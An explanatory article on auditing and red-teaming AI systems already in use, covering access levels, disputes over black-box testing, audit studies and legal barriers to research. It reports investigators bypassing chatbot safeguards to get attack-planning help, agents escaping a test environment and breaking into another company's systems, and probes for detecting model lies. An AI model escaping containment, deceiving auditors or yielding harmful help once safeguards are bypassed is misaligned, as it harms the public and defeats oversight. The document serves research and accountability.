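# Black-box auditing and red-teaming of AI systems in use, and their limits in preventing and repairing harm

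## What it means to audit or red-team a system already in use

Auditing and red-teaming are two ways of testing an artificial intelligence (AI) system for faults that harm people. Developers do much of this testing before release, but a product still needs it afterwards. Outsiders who test a released product usually have no more access than a customer, so they send inputs and study the outputs. They are testing the *deployed system*, meaning the whole product that people use: the model, its filters, its standing instructions, any connected tools and the interface. The *operator* is the company or public body that runs the system.

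A job applicant ran a simple test of this sort on iTutorGroup, a company that hired tutors in the United States to teach English online to students in China. She was over 55, and the application software rejected her. About a day later, HR Dive reported, she submitted the same information with a more recent date of birth, and the company offered her an interview. She complained to the U.S. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against job discrimination. The agency sued in May 2022, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. iTutorGroup, Inc*. iTutorGroup denied the allegations and settled the following year.

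It is doubtful that the case involved AI. The law firm Seyfarth pointed out that the complaint described only software that asked for a date of birth and turned away women of 55 or older and men of 60 or older. But the method also works on a trained model. If two applications differ in a single field and get different answers, that field is the likely cause, provided that the software did not change in between and its answers are not partly random. Chatbots' answers usually are partly random, so a single pair proves less about them. The applicant could not learn from her own two applications how many other people the software had turned away. The EEOC put the number at more than 200.

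### Two questions

Her test showed that the system could fail, and how. *Red-teaming* has the same purpose and is a deliberate search for inputs or situations in which a system fails, without any estimate of how often. An *audit* is a structured test of a system against a stated criterion, with a result that others can check. It is suited to finding out how often a system fails, and for whom.

In spring 2026, staff of the U.S. Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress, red-teamed ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok by covertly prompting them for help in planning attacks. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that the prompts triggered safeguards on every platform, and that the investigators bypassed them with common techniques and obtained usable information from all four in under 12 hours. The test showed that the safeguards could fail, but it gave no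 failure rate, and GAO did not claim one. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), the agency agreed that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and that the results did not support comparisons among the platforms.

Researchers at New York University put 193 questions drawn from real situations of stalking and digital abuse to four chatbots, two of them built to help survivors. Experts judged 86% of the answers inaccurate, incomplete or unsafe, as the Russian technology outlet iXBT reported in *86% ответов ИИ-чат-ботов на вопросы о преследовании и цифровом насилии оказались небезопасными* (2026). Counting only the unsafe answers, the share was 55% for GPT-4o, 65% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 74% for Aimee, one of the specialist bots. Both general-purpose models were old by the time the results came out. The researchers also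 wrote some questions in the voice of a would-be stalker posing as someone with a technical problem, and the two specialist bots complied with about two thirds of those.

The gap between 86% and 55% shows why an audit needs to state its criterion. The same problem arose in a well-known dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely a defendant in the U.S. criminal justice system is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica argued that COMPAS discriminated against Black defendants, because it found racial disparities in the tool's false positives, the people wrongly marked as likely to reoffend. The developer replied that the scores were calibrated, so a given score meant the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, use the dispute to show that two analyses of the same data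 can reach conflicting conclusions when nobody has set the measure of fairness beforehand.

People in the field use both terms more loosely than these definitions. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) treats red-teaming as one form of auditing, and MeriTalk calls GAO's exercise an audit. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) criticizes the use of "red teaming" for automated test suites that look much like benchmarks, and cites the AI developer Anthropic's narrower description of it as a "qualitative approach" that can come before quantitative evaluation. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) says red-teaming typically happens in controlled conditions with the developer's cooperation, which would exclude GAO's covert tests. For the most advanced AI developers, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses "auditing" only for verification based on deep access to non-public information, which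 would exclude almost everything an outsider can do with a customer account. A reader who meets either word in a published result therefore does best to check which of the two questions the testers asked and what they were able to see.

### Four kinds of access

To illustrate what testers can see, suppose an employer uses software to score job applications and choose whom to interview. In one year, 1,000 men and 1,000 women with similar qualifications apply, and the tool selects 200 of the men and 120 of the women.

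*Black-box access* lets a tester only send inputs to a system and see its outputs. With the hiring tool, a tester could write applications, submit them and note which ones lead to an interview. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare this access to how most people use Google Search or ChatGPT.

With *grey-box access*, a tester can send queries and also see some internal information. For the hiring tool, this might be the numerical score behind each yes or no, so the tester can see when an applicant was narrowly rejected. For a language model, it is often the probability the model gave to each possible next word.

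*White-box access* is full access to the model's internals, including its weights, which are the numbers set in training that determine its output. The tester can trace how the model arrives at a score and can train it further to see what behaviour results.

*Outside-the-box access* is access to information about how a system was built and is used, including documents, training data, logs, and the results of the operator's own tests. For the hiring tool, it would include the file of last year's 2,000 applications and their outcomes. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term because such information does not lie on the scale from black-box to white-box access. For example, someone could have every weight of the hiring model without knowing whom it had rejected.

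Casper and colleagues think serious scrutiny needs white-box and outside-the-box access, while Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should get at least black-box access, and more where the question requires it.

### Who does the testing

Cen and Alur sort auditors by who engages them. *Internal* auditors work for the organisation they examine. *External* auditors are independent but under contract to it. *Third-party* auditors have no such contract, and they include regulators, academics, journalists and non-profits. Ordinary users who test a product on their own initiative also belong in this group.

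Internal staff usually have the most access, often to the model's internals as well as the logs, though an employer that rents its hiring tool from a vendor may only be able to query the underlying model. But working inside the company can make their audits less rigorous. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) warns that internal auditors may go easy on a product to avoid slowing their colleagues down (Apollo offers external audits, so it has a stake in the comparison). An employer can also narrow the search in advance. In *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of people who red-team generative AI, one practitioner described a team that worked through a list of keywords and discussed nothing beyond it.

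A hired auditor's access depends on the contract. Vadlamani and colleagues list grey-box access as typical for trusted outside evaluators. Casper and colleagues, writing about developers of leading models in early 2024, knew only of arrangements that gave black-box access plus a few documents. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, developers can also influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that draws on non-public information. Some audits are required by law. New York City's Local Law 144, for example, obliges employers who use automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year, and to publish a summary.

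Unlike other third parties, regulators may have legal power to demand documents or logs. Public bodies do not always use such powers; GAO's investigators, for example, went in as ordinary customers. Academics and journalists mostly have black-box access, though the European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers special access to data and systems under some provisions. Users see even less, usually just the answers to their own requests, but there are many of them and they do things that no tester thought of. *Reality Check* (2025) describes members of the public as valuable red-teamers because they bring out "off-label" uses and failures in particular languages and cultures that experts may miss.

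### What changes after release

Until a product is released, testers have to guess how people will use it. Vadlamani and colleagues argue that many of the most consequential behaviours of AI systems emerge only after release. They cite Microsoft's Tay, a 2016 chatbot, as an example of uses that came to light after launch.

The inputs also change over time. In a recession, the hiring tool receives applications from people who would not have applied before, and applicants who learn what the software scores highly tailor their applications to it. A tool that treated men and women alike on the vendor's test data may stop doing so even if no one changes the software.

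A live product also has more parts than the model its developer tested. The hiring tool may depend on a program that reads uploaded files and on a database of past employees, and a fault may lie in either of them or in how the parts work together. Testing the whole product can catch such a fault, which a benchmark run on the model alone would miss, but a black-box tester often cannot tell which part caused it.

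Updates can also make a finding out of date before it is published. GAO ran its tests in spring 2026 and released the results on 18 November. By then, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026), Google said the tests had involved earlier models, and OpenAI had rerun the requests behind 325 of the responses on a newer model, which it said generally refused more. No independent party had verified OpenAI's result. The published finding therefore describes products that have since changed, and the only evidence about the current ones comes from the companies that sell them.

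The largest difference is that harm may already have happened. If the employer had found the gap between men and women before switching the tool on, the result would have been a delay. By the time it finds the gap a year later, 880 women have already been rejected, some because of the fault.

### Looking back, and trying hypothetical inputs

A tester can investigate those 880 rejections in two ways. A *retrospective* audit, in Cen and Alur's terms, examines what the system has already done. For the hiring tool, the auditor would use last year's file to compare the 20% of men selected with the 12% of women. ProPublica's audit of COMPAS had to be retrospective, because counting false positives requires knowing who went on to reoffend. A *prospective* audit either takes place before release or tries inputs that have not yet arisen, so a test of a live product is prospective when the tester makes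 up the inputs. Here the tester might submit pairs of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's sex.

Testing with pairs of invented applications isolates the cause of a gap in selection rates, because the applications in each pair differ only in the detail the tester changed. Real men and women also differ in work history and much else, any of which could produce a gap. The tester also doesn't need the operator's records. But this method doesn't identify anyone who actually lost a job, and if the invented applications are unlike those the employer receives, the gap between them may be a poor guide to the gap among real people. Reviewing past decisions identifies real people, whom somebody could then contact, but it requires records that the operator holds and may not want to share.

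### Detection, prevention, correction and repair

*Detection* means finding that a system causes harm or could cause it. With the hiring tool, detection is complete once someone establishes that the tool selects women at a lower rate than equally qualified men, even though nothing has changed for anyone yet.

*Prevention* means stopping harm before it reaches anyone, as when the employer tests the tool before first use and decides not to use it. *Correction* means changing the system or its use so that a fault does not recur. The vendor might retrain the model, or the employer might stop relying on its scores. Either change would benefit women the following year.

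*Repair* means making up for harm to particular people, for example through a new decision, an apology or compensation. Correction does none of this for last year's applicants. Repair is also harder to direct to the right people. If the tool had chosen women at the men's rate, it would have picked 80 more, but the two rates are not enough to identify which 80 of the 880 rejected women. The employer could reconsider every rejected application, offer something to all 880 women, or find a way to identify the people the fault affected.

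Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *What Comes After Harm?*, observe that auditing and red-teaming still aim to detect risk and prevent harm even when the system is already in use, and that few of these methods include a way to address harm that has occurred. Their term "reparative action" is broader than repair as defined here and includes reforms to systems and laws. They give the example of New York City's hiring law, which requires employers to publish audit results but not to act on them.

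The iTutorGroup settlement went further because a federal agency had sued. To repair the harm, the company agreed to pay $365,000 to the applicants its software had rejected because of their age, and to invite them to interview if it resumed hiring in the United States (EEOC, 2023). To correct the practice, an injunction barred it from requesting applicants' birth dates. Training and a new anti-discrimination policy were meant to prevent other cases. But the company had already stopped hiring tutors in the United States, so the interviews and most of the rules would matter only if it started again. The payment, about $1,800 each if 200 people shared it equally, was the only part of the repair that did not depend on the company's return.

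## What sending inputs and reading outputs can and cannot establish

The applicant who caught iTutorGroup's software needed only the software's responses to two applications. How much more an outsider can learn this way is disputed. In early 2024 Casper and colleagues listed five limits of testing a system through its inputs and outputs alone. Cathy O'Neil, whose company audits algorithms, replied that February in *Black box auditing is fine*, a post on her blog, mathbabe. She called all five points wrong, although she agreed with three of the claims and denied only that they mattered.

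### Five claimed limits and a reply

A system can receive far more inputs than anyone could try, so a tester has to guess which ones matter. Casper and colleagues conclude that queries alone cannot give a general understanding of a system and tend to miss failures outside the usual test sets. These failures include *jailbreaks* (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) and *backdoors* (hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger). If the hiring tool from the previous section rejects everyone who attended one small college, a tester who never enters that college's name will not discover the problem. A tester who finds one bad answer has proved that a failure exists, but even a thousand good answers prove little about the next one unless the tester assumes that it will be similar.

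O'Neil says her audits use all the historical data she can get, rather than guesses or invented inputs, to see how the system treated actual people. This works well for the hiring tool, because the data includes last year's graduates of the small college, and an auditor who thinks to sort by college can find them. It works less well for a chatbot, because a user may later type something that nobody has typed before, which no existing log can contain.

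A second problem is that outputs come from the whole system. When a chatbot refuses a request, a customer cannot tell whether the model declined or a separate filter blocked it. Casper and colleagues count this as a limit because engineers trace faults by studying components separately. O'Neil replies that an audit should decide whether something is going wrong, and that the people who fix the system can work out where. That division of labour suits an audit that finds harm better than one that finds the system safe. If testers report that a chatbot refuses to help plan an attack, but the filter did all the refusing, the result does not carry over to another product that uses the same model without the filter.

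A system can also pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning stays biased, as Casper and colleagues point out. O'Neil says an auditor doesn't care about the reasoning as long as the system "consistently" passes, preferably on a battery of tests. But consistency is hard to establish in advance. Suppose the hiring tool marks women down for career breaks and happens to mark men down equally for frequent job changes, so the selection rates match. If next year's male applicants have changed jobs less often, the rates will separate even though the tool hasn't changed. O'Neil's tests would catch this, but only after some women had lost interviews. Someone who knew how the tool scored applications could have seen the risk earlier.

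In some jurisdictions, including the European Union, a person harmed by an automated decision may have a right to an explanation. Many black-box methods produce one by altering the input and watching how the output changes, but Casper and colleagues say that these methods often fail to identify real causes. When asked for its reasons, a language model also tends to give ones that don't match how it reached its answer. O'Neil agrees that the methods are unreliable, but thinks explanations of algorithms are "almost always nonsense" in any case, so auditors should test for harm instead.

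The two sides disagree less here than they seem to. If a tool gives different answers to two applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, its answer depended on sex in that case, but the test does not show how the tool decides in general. A rejected applicant may be legally entitled to a reason, and O'Neil's advice does not provide one. Casper and colleagues would use white-box methods to find it, but they describe those methods as imperfect and still under research.

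Casper and colleagues say that black-box findings offer little help in fixing a fault. A developer's main option with a list of bad answers is to train the model on them, which may leave the underlying problem in place or create a new one. O'Neil agrees, and sees a reason to keep auditing and repair separate. An auditor who also earns money from repairs has an incentive to find problems, or to find only the fixable ones. But separating the two doesn't help an employer that rents its hiring tool. The employer may learn that the tool disadvantages women and be no more able than the auditor to find out why.

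### What counts as a black box

Part of this dispute is over what "black-box" means. O'Neil calls an audit black-box because she never opens the model, while Casper and colleagues use the term for a tester who has nothing except queries. O'Neil gets her historical data from companies that supply it or regulators that insist on it. Casper and colleagues would class such records as outside-the-box information, so by their definition her audits go well beyond black-box access. Cen and Alur's usage is closer to O'Neil's, since they describe observing the ratings that a hiring algorithm gives to applicants as a form of black-box access.

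An auditor with last year's file can compare real selection rates without sending any queries, while a tester limited to queries must invent applications. O'Neil's post defends auditing with such a file. It does not defend relying on queries alone, which is what Casper and colleagues criticize. Much of their paper concerns generative models, whose dangerous abilities may not yet have appeared in any log, while O'Neil writes about algorithms that have already made decisions about identifiable groups of people.

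New York City's hiring law relies on records, as O'Neil does. Cen and Alur explain that rules issued in 2023 require auditors to use historical data from the tool's use. Auditors may use test data, such as invented applications, only when there is too little historical data for a statistically significant result, and the published summary must then explain why they used test data and how they obtained it. The rules also forbid auditors to infer an applicant's race or sex, so the analysis excludes applicants who did not state theirs. An employer that never asked could therefore have thousands of records and still need test data.

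### Why queries are the minimum

Cen and Alur take a middle position. They compare four things an operator could let an auditor examine: the training data, the training procedure, the model's "skeleton" (its design without its weights) and the trained model.

A model's data, procedure and design can all point to problems. Around 2017, for example, Facebook's procedure for ranking posts gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. The company's data scientists later found that posts which drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and toxic content. Cen and Alur suggest that an earlier audit of the procedure might have made the company justify the weighting. But the same data, procedure or design can produce very different models, so auditors can attribute evidence to a particular system only if it comes from the trained model.

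If the hiring tool's training data contained few successful women, an auditor would have reason to suspect bias, but the vendor could reply that the finished tool corrects for the imbalance. Paired applications would test that claim directly, provided the auditor is testing the same system that real applicants face.

Query access also lets an auditor test a system without the operator handing over code, data or weights, and try situations that have not yet arisen. The same test works on a rival product or a redesigned version of the original, so a regulator could standardize it. Cen and Alur point out that software is unusually easy to examine this way. To test a company's human recruiters similarly, an auditor would have to gather everyone involved in hiring and have them judge a set of applications as they normally would.

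Queries cannot show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. The iTutorGroup applicant's test could not reveal whether a manager had ordered the age limit or a programmer had made a mistake, and much of U.S. law considers intent when deciding who is culpable. Cen and Alur decide how much further access to grant by treating an audit as a statistical hypothesis test and asking what more information the test needs. They doubt that auditors often need access to the entire development process, because an audit procedure meant for many systems cannot be tailored to the details of each one.

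### What a model's internals add

A tester who has a model's weights can calculate *gradients*, which measure how small changes to an input would change the output, and use them to search for an input that makes the system fail. Casper and colleagues report that on language models, this kind of search finds strings of apparent gibberish that a person would be very unlikely to try. Testers can sometimes work around not having the weights. People developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 on an openly available model, then sent them to the closed one.

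Testers can also *fine-tune* a model, which means training it further on a small set of examples. Developers use fine-tuning to suppress harmful abilities, but further fine-tuning on a few new examples can bring them back. This matters if the weights might leak or if the developer lets customers fine-tune the model.

Access to a model's internals can also help show that a failure is absent, which is the hardest task for a black-box tester. Casper and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that might flatter users by adapting its answers to their politics. A black-box tester could only collect conversations and look for signs of this. A tester with access to the internals could train a classifier to predict, from the model's internal activity, whether the user had claimed to be conservative or liberal. If the classifier failed, that would be stronger evidence that the model does not adapt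 its answers to the user's politics.

GAO's investigators asked the four chatbots for help in planning attacks and got it. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) therefore undersell black-box evaluation when they write, in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, that it mostly amounts to asking a machine whether it is safe.

None of this measures how much an auditor loses in practice by having only queries. Two studies from November 2026 tried to do so.

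### A search for planted flaws

To find out what an auditor misses, researchers need systems whose faults they already know. Liu and Yang (2026) built such systems for *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, using the records of a trial of 19,435 stroke patients in 36 countries. They trained four kinds of model, from logistic regression to a neural network, to predict death within six months and, separately, death or dependency at six months. Each model used 25 facts about a patient, such as age, blood pressure and whether the patient was conscious.

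That gave eight clean models. From each one they made three flawed copies, with one flaw per copy:

- The model predicts too low a risk for a subgroup, such as women with one particular visual deficit.
- The model treats an established risk factor as if it were protective.
- The predicted risk jumps or drops at an arbitrary point, such as a blood pressure of 159.

The flaws in the subgroups and at the arbitrary cut-offs were large enough to change a predicted risk of 50% to 27% or 73%.

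The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI. It could send made-up patients to a model and receive the predicted risk on a logarithmic scale, but it had no access to weights or files. It audited each of the 32 models three times, in separate sessions with a median length of 16 minutes. Its instructions listed the three kinds of problem to report but did not mention planted flaws. Liu and Yang set the rules for judging the answers before the first session, and a program applied them.

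Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 sessions, or 96%. The three sessions on each model always agreed, so the 95% confidence interval, 80% to 99%, is based on 23 successes in 24 models. Astra missed one flaw in all three sessions, a reversal of the effect of visuospatial disorder (difficulty in judging where things are) in one of the logistic regressions. It was the smallest of the eight reversals. A comparison script found all 24 flaws, but the researchers wrote it knowing which three kinds to look for and gave it a list of the established risk factors.

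One of the flaws Astra found reversed the effect of unconsciousness in a model, but this changed the prediction for only 1% of patients. An auditor working from hospital records would have had few such patients to study. Astra could invent any number of them because consciousness was one of the model's 25 inputs. O'Neil's reply does not mention this advantage of invented inputs over historical data. It would not help much with the small college in the hiring example, because the tester has to think of the college's name first.

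False alarms were a bigger problem. Astra reported 1,132 problems, and the program could check 1,089 of them against the models. Of these, 60% failed the check, when Liu and Yang had expected at most 10%. They then looked at why:

| Result of the check | Reports | Share of checkable reports |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 434 | 40% |
| Failed: present, but smaller than the threshold | 412 | 38% |
| Failed: true only for some patients | 79 | 7% |
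| Failed: not found in the model | 164 | 15% |

So most of the failed reports described something real but minor. But in 21 of the 24 sessions on clean models, Astra listed at least one problem, and in 11 of those 21 the problem at the top of the list was not in the model. On flawed models, the planted flaw nearly always came first. A hospital with only the list would struggle to tell a clean model from a seriously flawed one. It could check each item with further queries, though, and Liu and Yang recommend having a program do so before a person reads the list.

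The study also bears on Casper and colleagues' claim about general understanding. Astra wrote a formula to imitate each model, and on average the formulas reproduced about 98% of the variation in the model's predictions. For the two clean neural networks, giving Astra the weights as well barely improved the formulas. Liu and Yang did not repeat the search for flaws with the weights, so they cannot say whether weights would have helped there. The median formula had 128 terms, which is too long to be a useful explanation for a doctor. The models were also small, with 25 inputs and a numerical risk as output. A hiring tool that answers only yes or no reveals much less per query, and a chatbot accepts any text as input.

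An accurate description of a model also cannot show whether a surprising pattern is true of patients. Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships in the clean models, and 11% of them held among patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of inputs. An auditor needs data on what happened to people to tell whether such a pattern is an error or a discovery.

### How much access, data and computing an audit needs

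More access is only one way to strengthen an audit. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained a small neural network, which they call a *probe*, to do each of three audit tasks. They measured how well the probes did as they varied the level of access, the number of queries and the computing power available.

Their first task was to estimate the gap between a system's average predictions for two groups, like the 8-point gap between men and women in the hiring example. Access to the internals reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while going from a handful of queries to 100 reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller probes. A reduction of 0.04 is half the size of the gap in the hiring example, so the extra queries would make a real difference. Access to the internals helped little because the gap is a property of the outputs,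 and the main difficulty is collecting enough of them.

The results were very different when the probe had to detect a dishonest operator, one that returned the system's answer to some other input. The researchers chose substitute inputs that made the false answer plausible. A probe that saw only the yes-or-no answer did no better than chance, however many queries it had. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect, seeing the raw score behind each answer added 0.08 on average, and access to all the hidden layers (the model's intermediate calculations) added about 0.11 more. The resulting average of roughly 0.69 across all the query limits tested is far from reliable.

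For the third task, the probes had to detect lies by four openly available large language models. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been instructed to deceive and wrongly answered a question that it otherwise answered correctly. Probes with no hidden layers scored 0.90 on the same scale with 3,000 transcripts. Probes with one hidden layer scored 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000, and further layers added almost nothing.

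But those probes were trained on only one kind of lie. When Goyal and colleagues tested them on other kinds, such as a model denying that it knows an answer because the user has stated a harmful purpose, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and the most data. For some kinds of lie, more access made the results worse. An auditor of a live product would not know in advance which kind of lie to expect, so these results seriously weaken the case for white-box testing.

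These experiments also gave the auditor unusual advantages. In the first two tasks, the probe trained on more than a thousand other models for which the researchers knew the correct answers, and the systems were tiny classifiers with five inputs. But a better method than these probes might get more out of the same resources. The exact figures are therefore less useful than the pattern, which is that queries work well for questions about the outputs and much less well when someone may have arranged the outputs to look right. Goyal and colleagues also cite an auditing game in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only send queries did not.

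### Assurance levels

In practice, an auditor gets the access an operator agrees to. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Goyal and colleagues recount that three outside researchers then had six days at OpenAI's offices to investigate. The researchers worked on seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact non-public information from their report. They had information that no customer would see, but lacked the query access that Cen and Alur regard as the minimum.

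*Frontier AI Auditing*, co-authored by Casper, proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence readers can place in an audit of a leading AI developer. The levels are cumulative and differ mainly in how much the auditor must rely on the company's unverified claims.

At AAL-1, auditors spend a few weeks or months on one system. Unlike customers, they can query several versions, see the probabilities behind the outputs, and switch off the safety filters to study them separately from the model. They also receive some documents and written statements from the company. This access can reveal dangerous abilities that standard tests detect, but not abilities that take sophisticated effort to draw out or anything the company deliberately hides. GAO's covert tests used ordinary accounts and so had less access, but the chatbots' operators had no chance to prepare for them.

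An AAL-2 audit takes months and adds grey-box access, internal logs and interviews with staff in several departments. Auditors rerun some of the company's own tests, which can expose cherry-picked results, and check that the model they examine is the one in use. They still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them and that the areas they sampled are typical of the rest.

At AAL-3, the auditors have white-box access to all models, monitor the company continuously over several years, and have the authority to examine any system or decision. They also track how much computing the company uses, which should reveal a major undisclosed training run. AAL-4 is for cases where this is not enough, such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China. It adds short-notice hardware inspections, logs that reveal tampering, and several audit teams that work independently of one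 another.

The proposal dates from January 2026, when its writers thought only AAL-1 was achievable. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-year, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 possibly during 2027 if heavy investment began soon. They want all developers of leading AI systems to start at AAL-1, and the most advanced to aim for AAL-2 soon. The scheme doesn't cover an employer's hiring tool, but the same reasoning applies. A tester can start with queries to find out whether the tool treats women unfairly, but needs a way to check the vendor's statements if they suspect the vendor of hiding something.

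### The least access for each question

The access that an auditor needs depends on whether the answer lies in the outputs, in the model's internals or in the operator's files.

| Question | Least access that can answer it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Can the system give a harmful or wrong answer? | Black-box | How often it does so, and what other failures exist |
| Would changing one detail, such as an applicant's sex, change the answer? | Black-box | Whether the invented inputs resemble real ones |
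| How large is the gap between two groups on inputs that the auditor chooses? | Black-box, with enough queries | The gap among the people who actually use the system |
| How did the system treat real people last year? | Outside-the-box: records of its decisions | Whether the system or some other difference caused a gap |
| Did the model or a separate filter refuse the request? | Black-box, plus the ability to switch the filter off | Whether the public version has the same settings |
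| Did the operator return the system's real answer to a yes-or-no query? | Grey-box: raw scores, and preferably hidden layers | A good deal, since detection was unreliable even with all the layers |
| Could further training bring back a suppressed ability? | Permission to fine-tune the model | Abilities that the auditor's examples did not bring out |
| Why did the system reach this decision? | White-box for most methods | Whether the explanation is accurate |
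| Did the developer know about a fault, or follow its own rules? | Outside-the-box: documents and interviews | Whether the documents are complete |
| Is the company hiding a major training run? | AAL-3 | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring itself |
| Is the system free of a certain kind of failure? | None can guarantee it; white-box gives stronger evidence | Failures that no one has thought to look for |

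## Getting permission to test

Even black-box testing depends on the operator, because anyone who opens an account accepts the operator's terms of service, a contract that often forbids the inputs a tester needs to send. GAO's investigators had the backing of a federal agency when they covertly tested four chatbots. An academic or a journalist who tries the same prompts can lose the account and may fear a lawsuit.

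### What the terms forbid

Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared the terms that Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI had in force in November 2025. All five companies ban some form of "platform abuse", which often includes getting around a model's safeguards or evading a ban. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the terms prohibit outside research on how easily guardrails break, however useful the results.

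Other clauses affect work unrelated to attacks. Anthropic bars customers from building systems that infer emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. OpenAI bars its customers from classifying individuals by social behaviour or personal traits. It also bans national security uses unless it has reviewed and approved them, but Davidson and colleagues found no direct link for requesting a review.

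Testing the hiring tool would raise different problems. Many websites prohibit automated submissions and accounts in false names. A test with paired applications may need both, because estimating a gap can take hundreds of applications from people who don't exist, although the iTutorGroup applicant needed only two.

The companies have security reasons for these rules. Goyal and colleagues note that people can use ordinary query access to extract a model's training data, copy its abilities into another model or jailbreak it. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported paper, describes a stalemate in which developers restrict access for security reasons and evaluators lack the information they need. A tester's prompts can also look exactly like an attacker's, since a request for bomb-making instructions doesn't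 show whether the sender is testing the model or wants to build a bomb.

### Losing the account

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research. The paper omits most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, but it describes one case at Midjourney, which makes an image generator.

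The artist Reid Southen tested Midjourney's generator and, with Gary Marcus, published evidence of what they called a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, which soon cost him hundreds of dollars. It also blocked credit cards and email addresses, making it difficult to open new accounts. Midjourney then changed its terms to threaten suspension or legal action over such research. In one clause, it warned users who knowingly infringed copyright at the company's expense that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Southen is a co-author of the Longpre paper, so this is one side's account.

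Longpre and colleagues say that cases like this also affect researchers who have never lost an account. Some avoid the most offensive or dangerous subjects, and some share their results only with close contacts. The evidence comes from informal conversations among active researchers, so it leaves out anyone who gave up on the work. Many researchers prefer models such as Meta's Llama, which they can download and attack on their own computers. But testing these models tells them little about the filters and other parts of a product that runs on someone else's servers.

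### Lawsuits and prosecution

A company can also sue. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main U.S. law against computer misuse, allows civil suits against people who access a computer without authorization or exceed their authorized access. Longpre and colleagues think an AI developer could use it against researchers who make a model behave in ways the developer did not intend, although they call the legal analysis complex. OpenAI made a related accusation when the New York Times sued it, arguing that the case should be dismissed because the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

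Researchers who wanted to test job websites for discrimination using made-up profiles challenged the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) in court. In 2020 a federal judge held that breaking a website's terms is not in itself a crime under the Act. Another court may disagree, and companies can still close accounts or sue for breach of contract. In 2022 the U.S. Department of Justice said it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the CFAA, according to CyberScoop. The department defines such research in terms of security flaws, so the policy fits a test of whether data can be stolen through a chatbot better than a test of whether the chatbot gives women worse advice.

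Copyright law is a further risk. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) lets companies sue people who break technical locks on copyrighted works, and a company might argue that its safeguards are such a lock. Researchers asked for an exemption to investigate bias in generative AI, but the U.S. Copyright Office rejected the request in October 2024, reasoning that the obstacles to this research came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms.

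Permission from the company does not remove every legal risk. In some jurisdictions, knowingly making a model produce certain content is a crime whatever the purpose, particularly with images and video. Longpre and colleagues want governments to issue guidelines for such tests and, where appropriate, to protect the people who run them.

A tester who submits real job applications to the hiring tool is handling personal data, and in the European Union needs a legal basis for doing so. Using invented applicants avoids that problem, but a model can still reveal personal information from its training data or from another user's files. Longpre and colleagues propose that a tester who finds such data must stop, report it and delete every copy. Under some privacy laws, it is uncertain whether the discovery counts as a reportable data breach. HackerOne, which runs bug-bounty programmes that pay outsiders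 to report flaws, says that written authorization from the operator may help to show that it does not.

### The safe harbour proposal

A *safe harbour* is a promise of protection for people who follow agreed rules. Longpre and colleagues ask AI companies for two.

In the *legal* safe harbour, the company promises not to threaten or sue researchers who act in good faith. It treats their work as authorized under the CFAA, brings no claim under the DMCA and waives any of its terms that would forbid the research. If someone else sues a researcher, the company makes it known that the researcher acted in good faith.

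The *technical* safe harbour protects researchers' accounts. The company makes reasonable efforts not to penalize good-faith researchers, lets them appeal account restrictions and reinstates anyone it penalized wrongly. It also agrees not to limit research because the results might hurt its interests. Without this protection, a researcher could be safe from lawsuits but unable to finish the study.

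Both cover any behaviour that the company's usage policy forbids, including jailbreaks and hateful output. In return, researchers test only the systems in scope, avoid harming users, and promptly report what they find. They also keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

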